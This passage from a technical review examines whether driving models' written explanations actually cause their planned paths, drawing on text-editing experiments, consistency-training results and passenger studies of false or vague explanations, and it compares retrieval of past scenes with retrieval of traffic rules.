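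The table gives their results as percentages of this camera effect. The two sets of driving scenes are DriveLM, with 799 test scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, with 349.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Meaningless tokens | Another scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
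| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to having their text deleted than to a change in its meaning. On DriveLM, inserting another scene's decision moved AutoVLA's path only 0.012 metres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it 0.45 metres more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA's path seems to depend on some sentence being there, but often not on whether that sentence fits the scene.

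Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning more consistently. The largest effect is 19.46% of the camera effect, which corresponds to 0.64 metres on average along the path and 2.09 metres at its end. But deleting the model's text has almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently produce much the same path without the sentence, although the original sentence may have some influence and a contradictory one can still move the path.

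Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5 but lacks its reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from rewards. Alpamayo-1.5 responds much more to negated decisions and to decisions from other scenes, so training may be able to strengthen the link between the text and the path. Song and colleagues found no such benefit from reinforcement learning, but they rewarded position, speed and format, none of which required the path to match the text. This explanation is tentative because there is only one pair of Alpamayo models to compare.

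### Whether a good driver should ignore a false sentence

Following some of these edits would be dangerous. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the edited text says the path is clear, the model should still brake. In such cases, a small effect might be a sign of safe driving, and a large one would be worrying.

AutoVLA's results don't fit this objection well, although it has some force because a model might use its text only when the text agrees with the images. If the model were discarding the other scene's decision as wrong, its path should resemble the one it draws with no text. Instead, the path stays close to the original, and deleting the text moves it much further. The model appears to use the wrong sentence as it would the right one.

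Braking for a pedestrian despite a false sentence is good driving, but it doesn't show that a true sentence would have caused the braking. If the images can determine the path when the text is wrong, they may also determine it when the text is right. A fairer test would use scenes with two safe options, such as passing an obstacle on either side, and change which option the text describes.

The score also depends on how large a change the edit calls for, because it measures the change in path as a share of the 3.28 metres that Alpamayo-1.5's path moves when the cameras are blanked. Suppose an edit changes "nudge left" to "nudge right", and the model moves half a metre to the right instead of half a metre to the left. The paths end one metre apart, and if they separate evenly, the average distance between them is half a metre, or 15% of 3.28 metres. A model that followed the text completely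 could therefore get a score that looks weak. For an edit that changes a stop into driving on, 15% would be a much poorer response. The published averages combine edits of different sizes, so it is hard to tell from 19.46% how closely the model follows the text.

### Stated left and right, and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also examined unedited answers. They selected scenes where the model's answer described an upcoming move left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

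| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between the median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the directions the models state provide almost no information about which side their paths reach.

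But a bend can determine which side a path ends on. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane for 60 metres ends about 3.6 metres to the right of its original heading. If it also nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends 3.1 metres to the right, so the test would count "nudge left" as false even though the car did nudge left. In their own annotation instructions, Foutter and colleagues warn that a sideways offset on a curving road isn't evidence of a manoeuvre. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may also end where it would have ended without the nudge.

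These problems probably affect Alpamayo more than AutoVLA. The printed Alpamayo examples are mostly small nudges, while AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests turns or lane changes. The tiny gap between Alpamayo-1.5's medians is also inconclusive. If bends scatter the endpoints by about 4 metres and the 155 scenes divide evenly between left and right, the gap has a standard error of about 0.8 metres, so the test could easily miss a one-metre effect. Measuring each path from the centre of its lane would be a better test. Bends don't distort the text-editing experiment, because it compares paths for the same scene.

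AutoVLA's stated direction usually matches its path, but there is little sign that the text causes the motion, since changing the decision in the text has little effect. Both could instead follow from the driving instructions in its input, such as "turn left". Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on its path, although its stated directions did poorly on the check for agreement between text and path, which is a weak test.

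AutoVLA is the closest comparison for RAG-Driver's control prediction because both models write text first and then motion tokens in the same sequence. A developer could apply the same method to RAG-Driver by replacing "comes to a stop" and "because traffic has stopped in front" with a description of a steady drive on a clear road, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged, and letting the model predict the speed. The developer would then compare that speed with the one the model predicts from a reworded version of the original sentences. At about four seconds per answer, one pass through the 2,123 test clips would take less than two and a half hours.

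### Removing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues edited camera images to test how models respond to a change in the scene. When a model named an object as its reason, such as a stopped truck, they erased the object along with visible traces like shadows and reflections. The model then wrote a new reason and drew a new path. They prepared images for 157 named objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

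The models stopped citing the missing objects, which is a good result for accuracy. But it doesn't show that the explanations reflect what decided the action, because a model that only described the video, with no influence on the driving, would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer there.

The paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation was that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

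### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

The later version improved sideways accuracy most reliably when its explanation was also better. But it often drew the better path when neither explanation fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version's explanation. Foutter and colleagues fairly call the link between reasoning quality and driving inconclusive. However, the annotator was judging the accuracy of the explanations, and training could have improved how the model turns a given reason into a path, so better driving with an unchanged explanation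 doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to run the five consistency checks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the answers in Pinocchio's training set of 40,000 records. On 100 sample answers, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a smaller model, reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, the average of its accuracy on consistent cases and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

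The planner's training reward includes the logarithm of Pinocchio's estimated probability that each part is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, these terms add up to −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.72, so one clear contradiction greatly reduces the reward. The planner also receives rewards for an accurate path and the correct format.

The next table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on US scenes. Gemini judged the consistency of the answers.

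| Training | Average path error (m) | Passed all five checks | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of annotated examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward including Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent answers by 18 percentage points compared with the reward for path accuracy, and by 4 points compared with the reward for expert-like reasoning. Its path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio and then judged the result, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that Gemini accepts. The human check can't rule this out because it covered answers collected before this training.

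A reward for path accuracy alone also raised consistency, from 27.7% to 43.4%. This could happen without the text having more influence on the path, because a better path will more often match a sensible description. Pinocchio's reward could similarly teach the planner to describe a path it would have chosen anyway.

Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner changed its path appropriately in 21 of them (31.8%). In only five (7.6%), it both recognised the hazard in its reasoning and correctly attributed its response to it. In the other 16, the planner responded to the hazard but its reasoning didn't give the hazard as the cause. These are serious failures for someone relying on the explanation, even though the car's response was right.

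Alpamayo-1.5 achieved the combined result in 4.6% of scenes, or about three. Foutter and colleagues report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes is too small to show that one planner is more faithful than the other. They also describe the results as a directional signal, because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

### Reasons taken from a planner's own calculation

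Consistency training starts from reasons that someone wrote after seeing the action. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from the program that chose the action. It runs three rule-based planners in simulation and records their calculations at each step, including the rule that applied, the options and the final choice. A converter turns these records into text, and a four-billion-parameter language model learns to write this text and then the path.

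In one example, the car approaches a red light at 4.34 metres per second on a road with a target speed of 10. The text says that the light is 11.6 metres away, that the car needs a gap of 12.9 metres, and that it will therefore slow by 0.28 metres per second squared. These terms match the *Intelligent Driver Model*, one of the three planners, which in its standard form sets the acceleration to

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

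where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ is the speed, $v_0$ is the target speed, $s$ is the gap and $s^*$ is the gap the car needs. With $a$ equal to 1, the numbers in the text give 1 − 0.04 − 1.24, or about −0.28. The red light and the short gap really are why this planner brakes, so the explanation is faithful to the planner.

The trained language model learns to produce similar text and paths from camera images, recent motion and the route, without running this formula. Gao and colleagues call the reasoning "action-bearing by construction", but the construction guarantees this only for the planner. The language model could learn to write the text from the images and predict the path from the motion history, as Song and colleagues' model seems to have done when they reversed its motion history.

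There is some reason to expect a stronger link between explanation and action here. With three cameras, training on detailed reasoning reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of paths whose error exceeded a set limit from 8.30% to 6.40%. The reasoning therefore had a practical effect, unlike the reasoning in Song and colleagues' experiment.

The text itself may explain the difference. In the red-light example, the detailed version gives the car's speed after every half-second, and the path can be calculated from those speeds. The car covers 4.34 × 0.5 = 2.17 metres in the first half-second and 4.2 × 0.5 = 2.10 metres in the next, which gives the printed positions of 2.17 and 4.27 metres. A model that takes its own text as input therefore already has most of the path. A sentence such as "because traffic has stopped in front" contains no such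 numbers.

Even so, better paths don't prove that the trained model uses the text when it drives. Learning to write the planner's calculations may have improved its internal representation of the scene, so it might draw an equally good path without the text. Gao and colleagues report no test in which they change or delete the text after training. A simple check would be to change the distance to the red light in the model's text from 11.6 to 30 metres, leave the images alone, and see whether the path changes. They ran all their tests open-loop in simulation and scored the model against the rule-based planners' paths.

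A retrieval system could store planner records of this kind in its memory instead of onlookers' guesses. Each retrieved example would then contain the planner's real reason for choosing a past action. But the model could still copy that reason into its answer and take the speed from the motion record, so its explanation of the present action might be no more faithful than before.

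## Whether people can safely rely on the explanations

An explanation can reassure a passenger even if it had nothing to do with the car's decision. The amount of harm this does depends on what people use the explanation for.

### What different people need

When a passenger feels the car brake and wants to know whether something is wrong, a plausible explanation is enough to calm her, but it also has to be accurate if she uses it to decide whether to ask the car to stop or whether to ride in it again. She may also have a question that a fixed pair of sentences doesn't answer. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) describes a study in which people watched six videos filmed from inside a car, two of ordinary driving, two of near-crashes and two of crashes, and asked an assistant their own questions. A hidden researcher supplied the assistant's answers from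 facts that people had already recorded about each video, whereas RAG-Driver has no such checked facts to draw on.

A safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the automation fails, so she needs accurate information early. The hardest failures for her are silent ones, in which the system gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studies interfaces for such failures with 48 drivers already familiar with this kind of automation. An explanation of what the car has just done comes too late to help her, particularly with RAG-Driver's delay of about four seconds.

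Engineers need faithful explanations because the right fix depends on what caused the car's action. Suppose a car brakes on an empty road and the explanation mentions a pedestrian. If the system mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the engineer should work on the detector. If the motion record caused the braking and the pedestrian came from a retrieved example, a better detector will not stop the braking.

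An accident investigator needs explanations to be both accurate and faithful, and can check accuracy against the recording. Faithfulness is harder to establish afterwards, especially if the developer has added scenes to the memory since the accident. The same search may then return different examples, and the model may write a different explanation. The investigator would need a saved copy of the two retrieved scenes, or of the whole memory as it was on the day of the accident.

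Researchers have long treated the different audiences for driving explanations separately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists studies aimed at developers, backup drivers, regulators and other road users. But most experiments on spoken or written explanations have tested passengers, and they have mostly measured their feelings.

### When the explanation is wrong and the driving is right

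Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how passengers react to false explanations. They made short videos of a simulated car that always drove lawfully and well, with explanations shown on the dashboard and spoken in a synthetic voice. Each video had three versions. The first had a correct explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second had the right action but the wrong reason, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. The third had both wrong, with the explanation that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

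The 232 participants each watched and rated all three versions of nine scenes. Kaufman and colleagues later dropped three of the 27 videos because the driving in them turned out not to be perfect.

| Rating | Explanation right | Only the reason wrong | Action and reason wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
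| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between columns was statistically significant. A wrong reason alone reduced the share of people who would rely on the car by a third. RAG-Driver made this kind of error when it correctly described the car as slowing but attributed this to a stop sign that wasn't there.

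Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was identical, but the drop seems reasonable. If the explanation reports what the car perceived, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse error next time. Among the videos in which the stated action was wrong, confidence was about half a point lower when that action would have caused a crash.

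Passengers can judge a car's driving from its explanations only when the explanations come from the same perception that steers the car. If a system copies its reason from a past scene, the accuracy of that reason may not show how well the car is driving. Passengers could then lose confidence in a car that had detected a pedestrian, or keep trusting one that had not.

We can't tell from this experiment whether people catch errors in practice. Kaufman and colleagues didn't ask participants to judge whether an explanation was true. The setup also made errors easier to notice, because participants were watching the road and saw each scene three times with different explanations. There was no condition without explanations, so we can't tell whether a correct explanation made people more comfortable than no explanation would have. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6.

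### Vague explanations hide errors

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) asked how specific an explanation should be when the car's perception is imperfect. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car drove safely on every ride.

On one ride, the explanations were deliberately vague. Traffic lights were described as "traffic signs" with no colour given, pedestrians as "road users", and anything else that moved as a "vehicle". The other two rides had specific explanations, which exposed the car's perception errors, such as mistaking a car for a van. On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. Participants could press a button during each ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards they answered questions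 on a seven-point scale.

| Ride | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors clearly made people more anxious, by more than a point compared with either of the other rides. The results for feelings of safety are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract links vague explanations to feeling less safe, but the scores for the vague ride and the nearly error-free specific ride differ by only 0.04, and the pairwise tests found no significant difference between the vague ride and either of the others. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) had reported that vague and specific explanations had similar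 effects on safety and anxiety. That paper seems to report on the same 39 people, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

The ride with vague explanations is worrying because passengers felt about as safe as they did with specific, nearly always correct ones, even though the vague wording would have hidden mistakes. "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" is true whether or not the car has read the light correctly. Many BDD-X justifications are similarly vague. "Because traffic has stopped in front" fits a queue, an accident or a delivery van, so a passenger would seldom notice if the car had misread the scene.

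A passenger on the ride with many errors wrote that they wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check the car's decisions. Checking is unpleasant for a passenger, but it is a safety driver's job. Omeiza and colleagues similarly think that exposing small perception errors could help remote operators and developers, but question whether it benefits passengers.

Both experiments used scripted errors and participants who had nothing else to do. *When2Talk* (2026), which is about when an in-car assistant should speak, cites evidence that passengers process explanations differently when they are busy. A passenger reading on her phone can't check the explanation against the road, so she may react more like people given advice they can't check than like Kaufman and colleagues' participants.

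Results from outside driving are discouraging. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), one earlier experiment found that explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether correct or incorrect. Another found that people who saw one explanation at a time, as passengers do, trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues from similar experiments that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing its content.

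### Whether seeing the past scene helps

A retrieval system could show people the past scene it found, but none of these driving experiments did so, and no published study seems to have either. It is therefore unclear whether seeing that scene would help passengers catch errors or only make them trust the car more. The closest evidence comes from experiments with pictures of birds.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to name the species in 12 photographs, with reference pictures available. After each answer, participants saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestions were right for 7 of the 12 photographs. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the two training images closest to the photograph by cosine similarity, which is how RAG-Driver picks its two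 scenes. The remaining groups saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI, either alone or combined with the similar images.

Because participants answered twice, Casolin and colleagues could separate people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. They calculated two shares for each person:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{correct first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

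$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met correct advice}}$$

If someone is right about four birds that the AI gets wrong and sticks to three of those answers, her self-reliance is 75%. Higher is better on both measures.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Self-reliance | AI reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
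| Nothing | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Map of influential pixels | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Two similar images | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Similar images with maps | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar images followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their final accuracy was no better. If the four groups were about equal in size, the fall in self-reliance from 88.8% to 79.3% is about two standard errors, and the rise in AI reliance is about one and a half. The figures are imprecise because the AI was wrong only five times and participants were initially right on just under 60% of the photographs, leaving about three relevant cases per person. Casolin and colleagues conclude that examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

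An earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found evidence to the contrary. People estimated incomes and classified biographies with the help of an AI that was right 62.5% of the time. Those who saw similar examples did better than either people or the AI alone, and they kept their usual accuracy when the AI was wrong.

The studies may conflict because the earlier one showed examples with their labels, while Casolin and colleagues left the labels out. With labels, a person can see that a similar case had a different answer, which is a reason to doubt the AI. RAG-Driver's scenes also have labels, which are the annotator's sentences. But if the model has copied its reason from the nearest scene, the label will match the explanation exactly, and the scene will seem to support the explanation even when it is wrong.

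Whether people can check an explanation also depends on how much time they have. Casolin and colleagues cite evidence that people check an explanation when checking is easy and a correct decision is worth more to them. An investigator can replay a past scene as often as necessary, but a passenger would have to look away from the road to watch a clip, and the manoeuvre would be over before she finished.

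A fairly simple, direct test would have participants watch a drive, say why they think the car braked, read the car's explanation with or without the retrieved scene, and then answer again. Some explanations should be false, and some of the false ones should be based on the retrieved scene participants are shown. Researchers would report how many false explanations participants caught and how many true ones they rejected.

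### How a memory can mislead

The most awkward failure occurs when the retrieved scene closely resembles the present one but differs in the one fact that determines what the car should do. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Massachusetts rule that lets a car pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. Suppose the stored scene shows a car passing such a bus because a barrier separates the two directions, and the present road looks much the same but has no barrier. The stored scene would then support passing the bus while children may be crossing.

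Sometimes the memory contains no matching scene. If a loose horse is standing in the lane and no stored scene contains one, the two examples RAG-Driver retrieves might show slow traffic instead. They would make the explanation "because traffic is moving slowly" more likely, and someone reading it would not learn that the car had met something new.

A precedent can also come from a place with different traffic rules. In much of the US, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, so a stored scene might record that the car did this "because the road is clear". In London the same turn is illegal, and because traffic keeps left, it also crosses the path of oncoming cars. Yuan and colleagues suggest that retrieval worked in London because the search can still find US scenes that are relatively similar to the current one. That may help with differences in appearance, but the search does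 not compare traffic laws.

Human error is harder to spot because the annotation gives a reason for it. For example, if a driver rolls through a stop sign, the annotator might write that the car continues "because there is no cross traffic", which reads like good practice once it is in the memory. The annotators were asked to explain each action, not to approve it, although Yuan and colleagues call the retrieved scenes expert demonstrations. A system that stores its own drives could retrieve its own mistakes in the same way.

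Finally, accidental damage or tampering can leave false records in a memory, and explanations based on them may look no different from the rest.

### Saying that there is no precedent

To guard against missing matches, the system could report that it has no precedent when no past scene meets a minimum similarity to the current one. A developer would need people to judge whether the retrieved reason fits each scene in a sample in order to choose that minimum.

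Suppose they judge 1,000 scenes and find that 800 have a fitting precedent. If a minimum similarity score accepts 720 of those 800 and 40 of the 200 poor matches, the share of accepted precedents that fit rises from 80% to about 95%. However, 240 scenes are left without a precedent, including 80 that had a good one. The 40 poor matches accepted are likely to include the most dangerous near-matches, such as the road without a barrier. A minimum score also wouldn't filter out foreign rules or stored errors, because these don't depend on how alike two scenes are.

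The system also needs a fallback for when the search finds no similar scenes. Yuan and colleagues don't report how the model they trained with examples behaves without them. It might be safer to use a second model in these cases, or to give only the action explanation and state that the reason is uncertain. *When2Talk* cites evidence that telling people about uncertainty can help them judge a system's capabilities.

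There is little evidence that setting a minimum similarity score works for retrieving past driving scenes. Driving-RAG sets one, but the improvement that Chang and colleagues measured came from its separate check on vehicles and lanes. Cai and colleagues use a threshold of 0.28 when they search traffic regulations, but another developer couldn't simply adopt that number because it depends on the embedding model and how the search measures similarity.

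### Looking up rules instead of experiences

A written rule doesn't reproduce a driver's mistakes, and we know where it applies. Cai and colleagues built a system on this idea, using a collection of Boston's traffic regulations, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, 12 court cases and 10 informal driving norms.

The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o examines the camera images and writes a short description of the situation.
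2. A search by embedding finds the most relevant paragraphs, and a second search picks out the five best sentences from them.
3. GPT-4o sorts the results into mandatory rules and safety advice, then checks each possible action. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the advice.
4. The system keeps only the actions that pass both checks and cites the rules it applied.

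Cai and colleagues wrote 30 test situations, including some that driving datasets seldom contain, and compared GPT-4o with and without the retrieved rules. They also tested the system on real driving data and in a car on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-4o alone wrongly rejected turning left on red from one one-way street into another and passing the school bus on a divided road, but it accepted both when given the Massachusetts texts. It answered correctly either way about a right turn on red with pedestrians crossing.

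Another case is less convincing. The car is on the through road at a T-junction without signs, and the retrieved passage advises drivers to make sure that others are yielding "even though you may have the legal right-of-way". With this passage, the system classified driving on at a constant speed as unsafe and illegal. Without it, GPT-4o had classified the same action as unsafe but legal, which seems closer to the passage's meaning. One of the system's main purposes is to distinguish advice from law, so a mistake of this kind would matter to an investigator, who might read in the log that the system had classified an action as illegal when it was only unwise.

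Rules handle differences between places well, because a developer can replace Boston's documents with London's. The cited rule is also more likely than a retrieved scene to have affected the action, because the system discards any action that fails the checks. But GPT-4o may not have reached its verdict through the reasoning it wrote. If it misreads the traffic light in the first step, the system will apply the correct rule to the wrong situation. Each decision also needs at least two calls to a large model, so delay is likely to be a problem, as it is for SafeAuto.

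*SafeDriveRAG* tests retrieved safety knowledge on a larger scale, but it does not test driving. Its memory contains about 1.32 million tokens of traffic laws, driving guides and accident manuals. A program links the people, objects and ideas in these texts into a graph. To answer a question, the system finds matching entries in the graph, follows their links and gives the model up to five entries and three passages. The test set has 228,000 questions about accident videos, unusual road scenes and general safety knowledge.

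Retrieval helped most on general safety knowledge, where the average score for five models rose by 14.57 points, probably because many of the general questions come from driving tests and the guides cover the same material. Scores on accident questions rose least, partly because the video and retrieved text together were too long for these small models and the system had to cut the input.

The multiple-choice results reveal a weakness. Some questions have several right answers, and a model has to pick all of them to score.

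| Model | One right answer, without → with retrieval | Several right answers, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 54.9% → 65.4% | 46.2% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 61.4% → 67.8% | 58.7% → 58.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 22.9% → 36.5% | 13.2% → 10.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 57.5% → 65.5% | 38.3% → 42.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 37.9% → 51.4% | 48.2% → 45.2% |

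Every model improved on questions with one right answer, but three of the five got worse on questions with several. A retrieved passage that covers one right answer may lead a model to overlook the others. On the road, several rules often apply at once. A driver turning at a green light may also have to yield to pedestrians and oncoming cars, and an explanation that mentions only the light leaves out the duty to yield, which matters most.

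The graph itself improves the score only slightly. On a tenth of the general-knowledge test, graph search scored 62.07% and plain text search scored 60.18%, but the graph searches took 884 seconds in total, compared with 46 for the plain ones. A developer whose car has limited computing power might sensibly choose the plain search.

Neither system replaces the explanations that RAG-Driver was built to give. A traffic law can determine whether the car may pass a school bus, but most braking has an ordinary cause, such as a slower car ahead. To explain that braking, the system has to report correctly what is on the road, and retrieving traffic laws helps with this no more than retrieving similar past scenes does.
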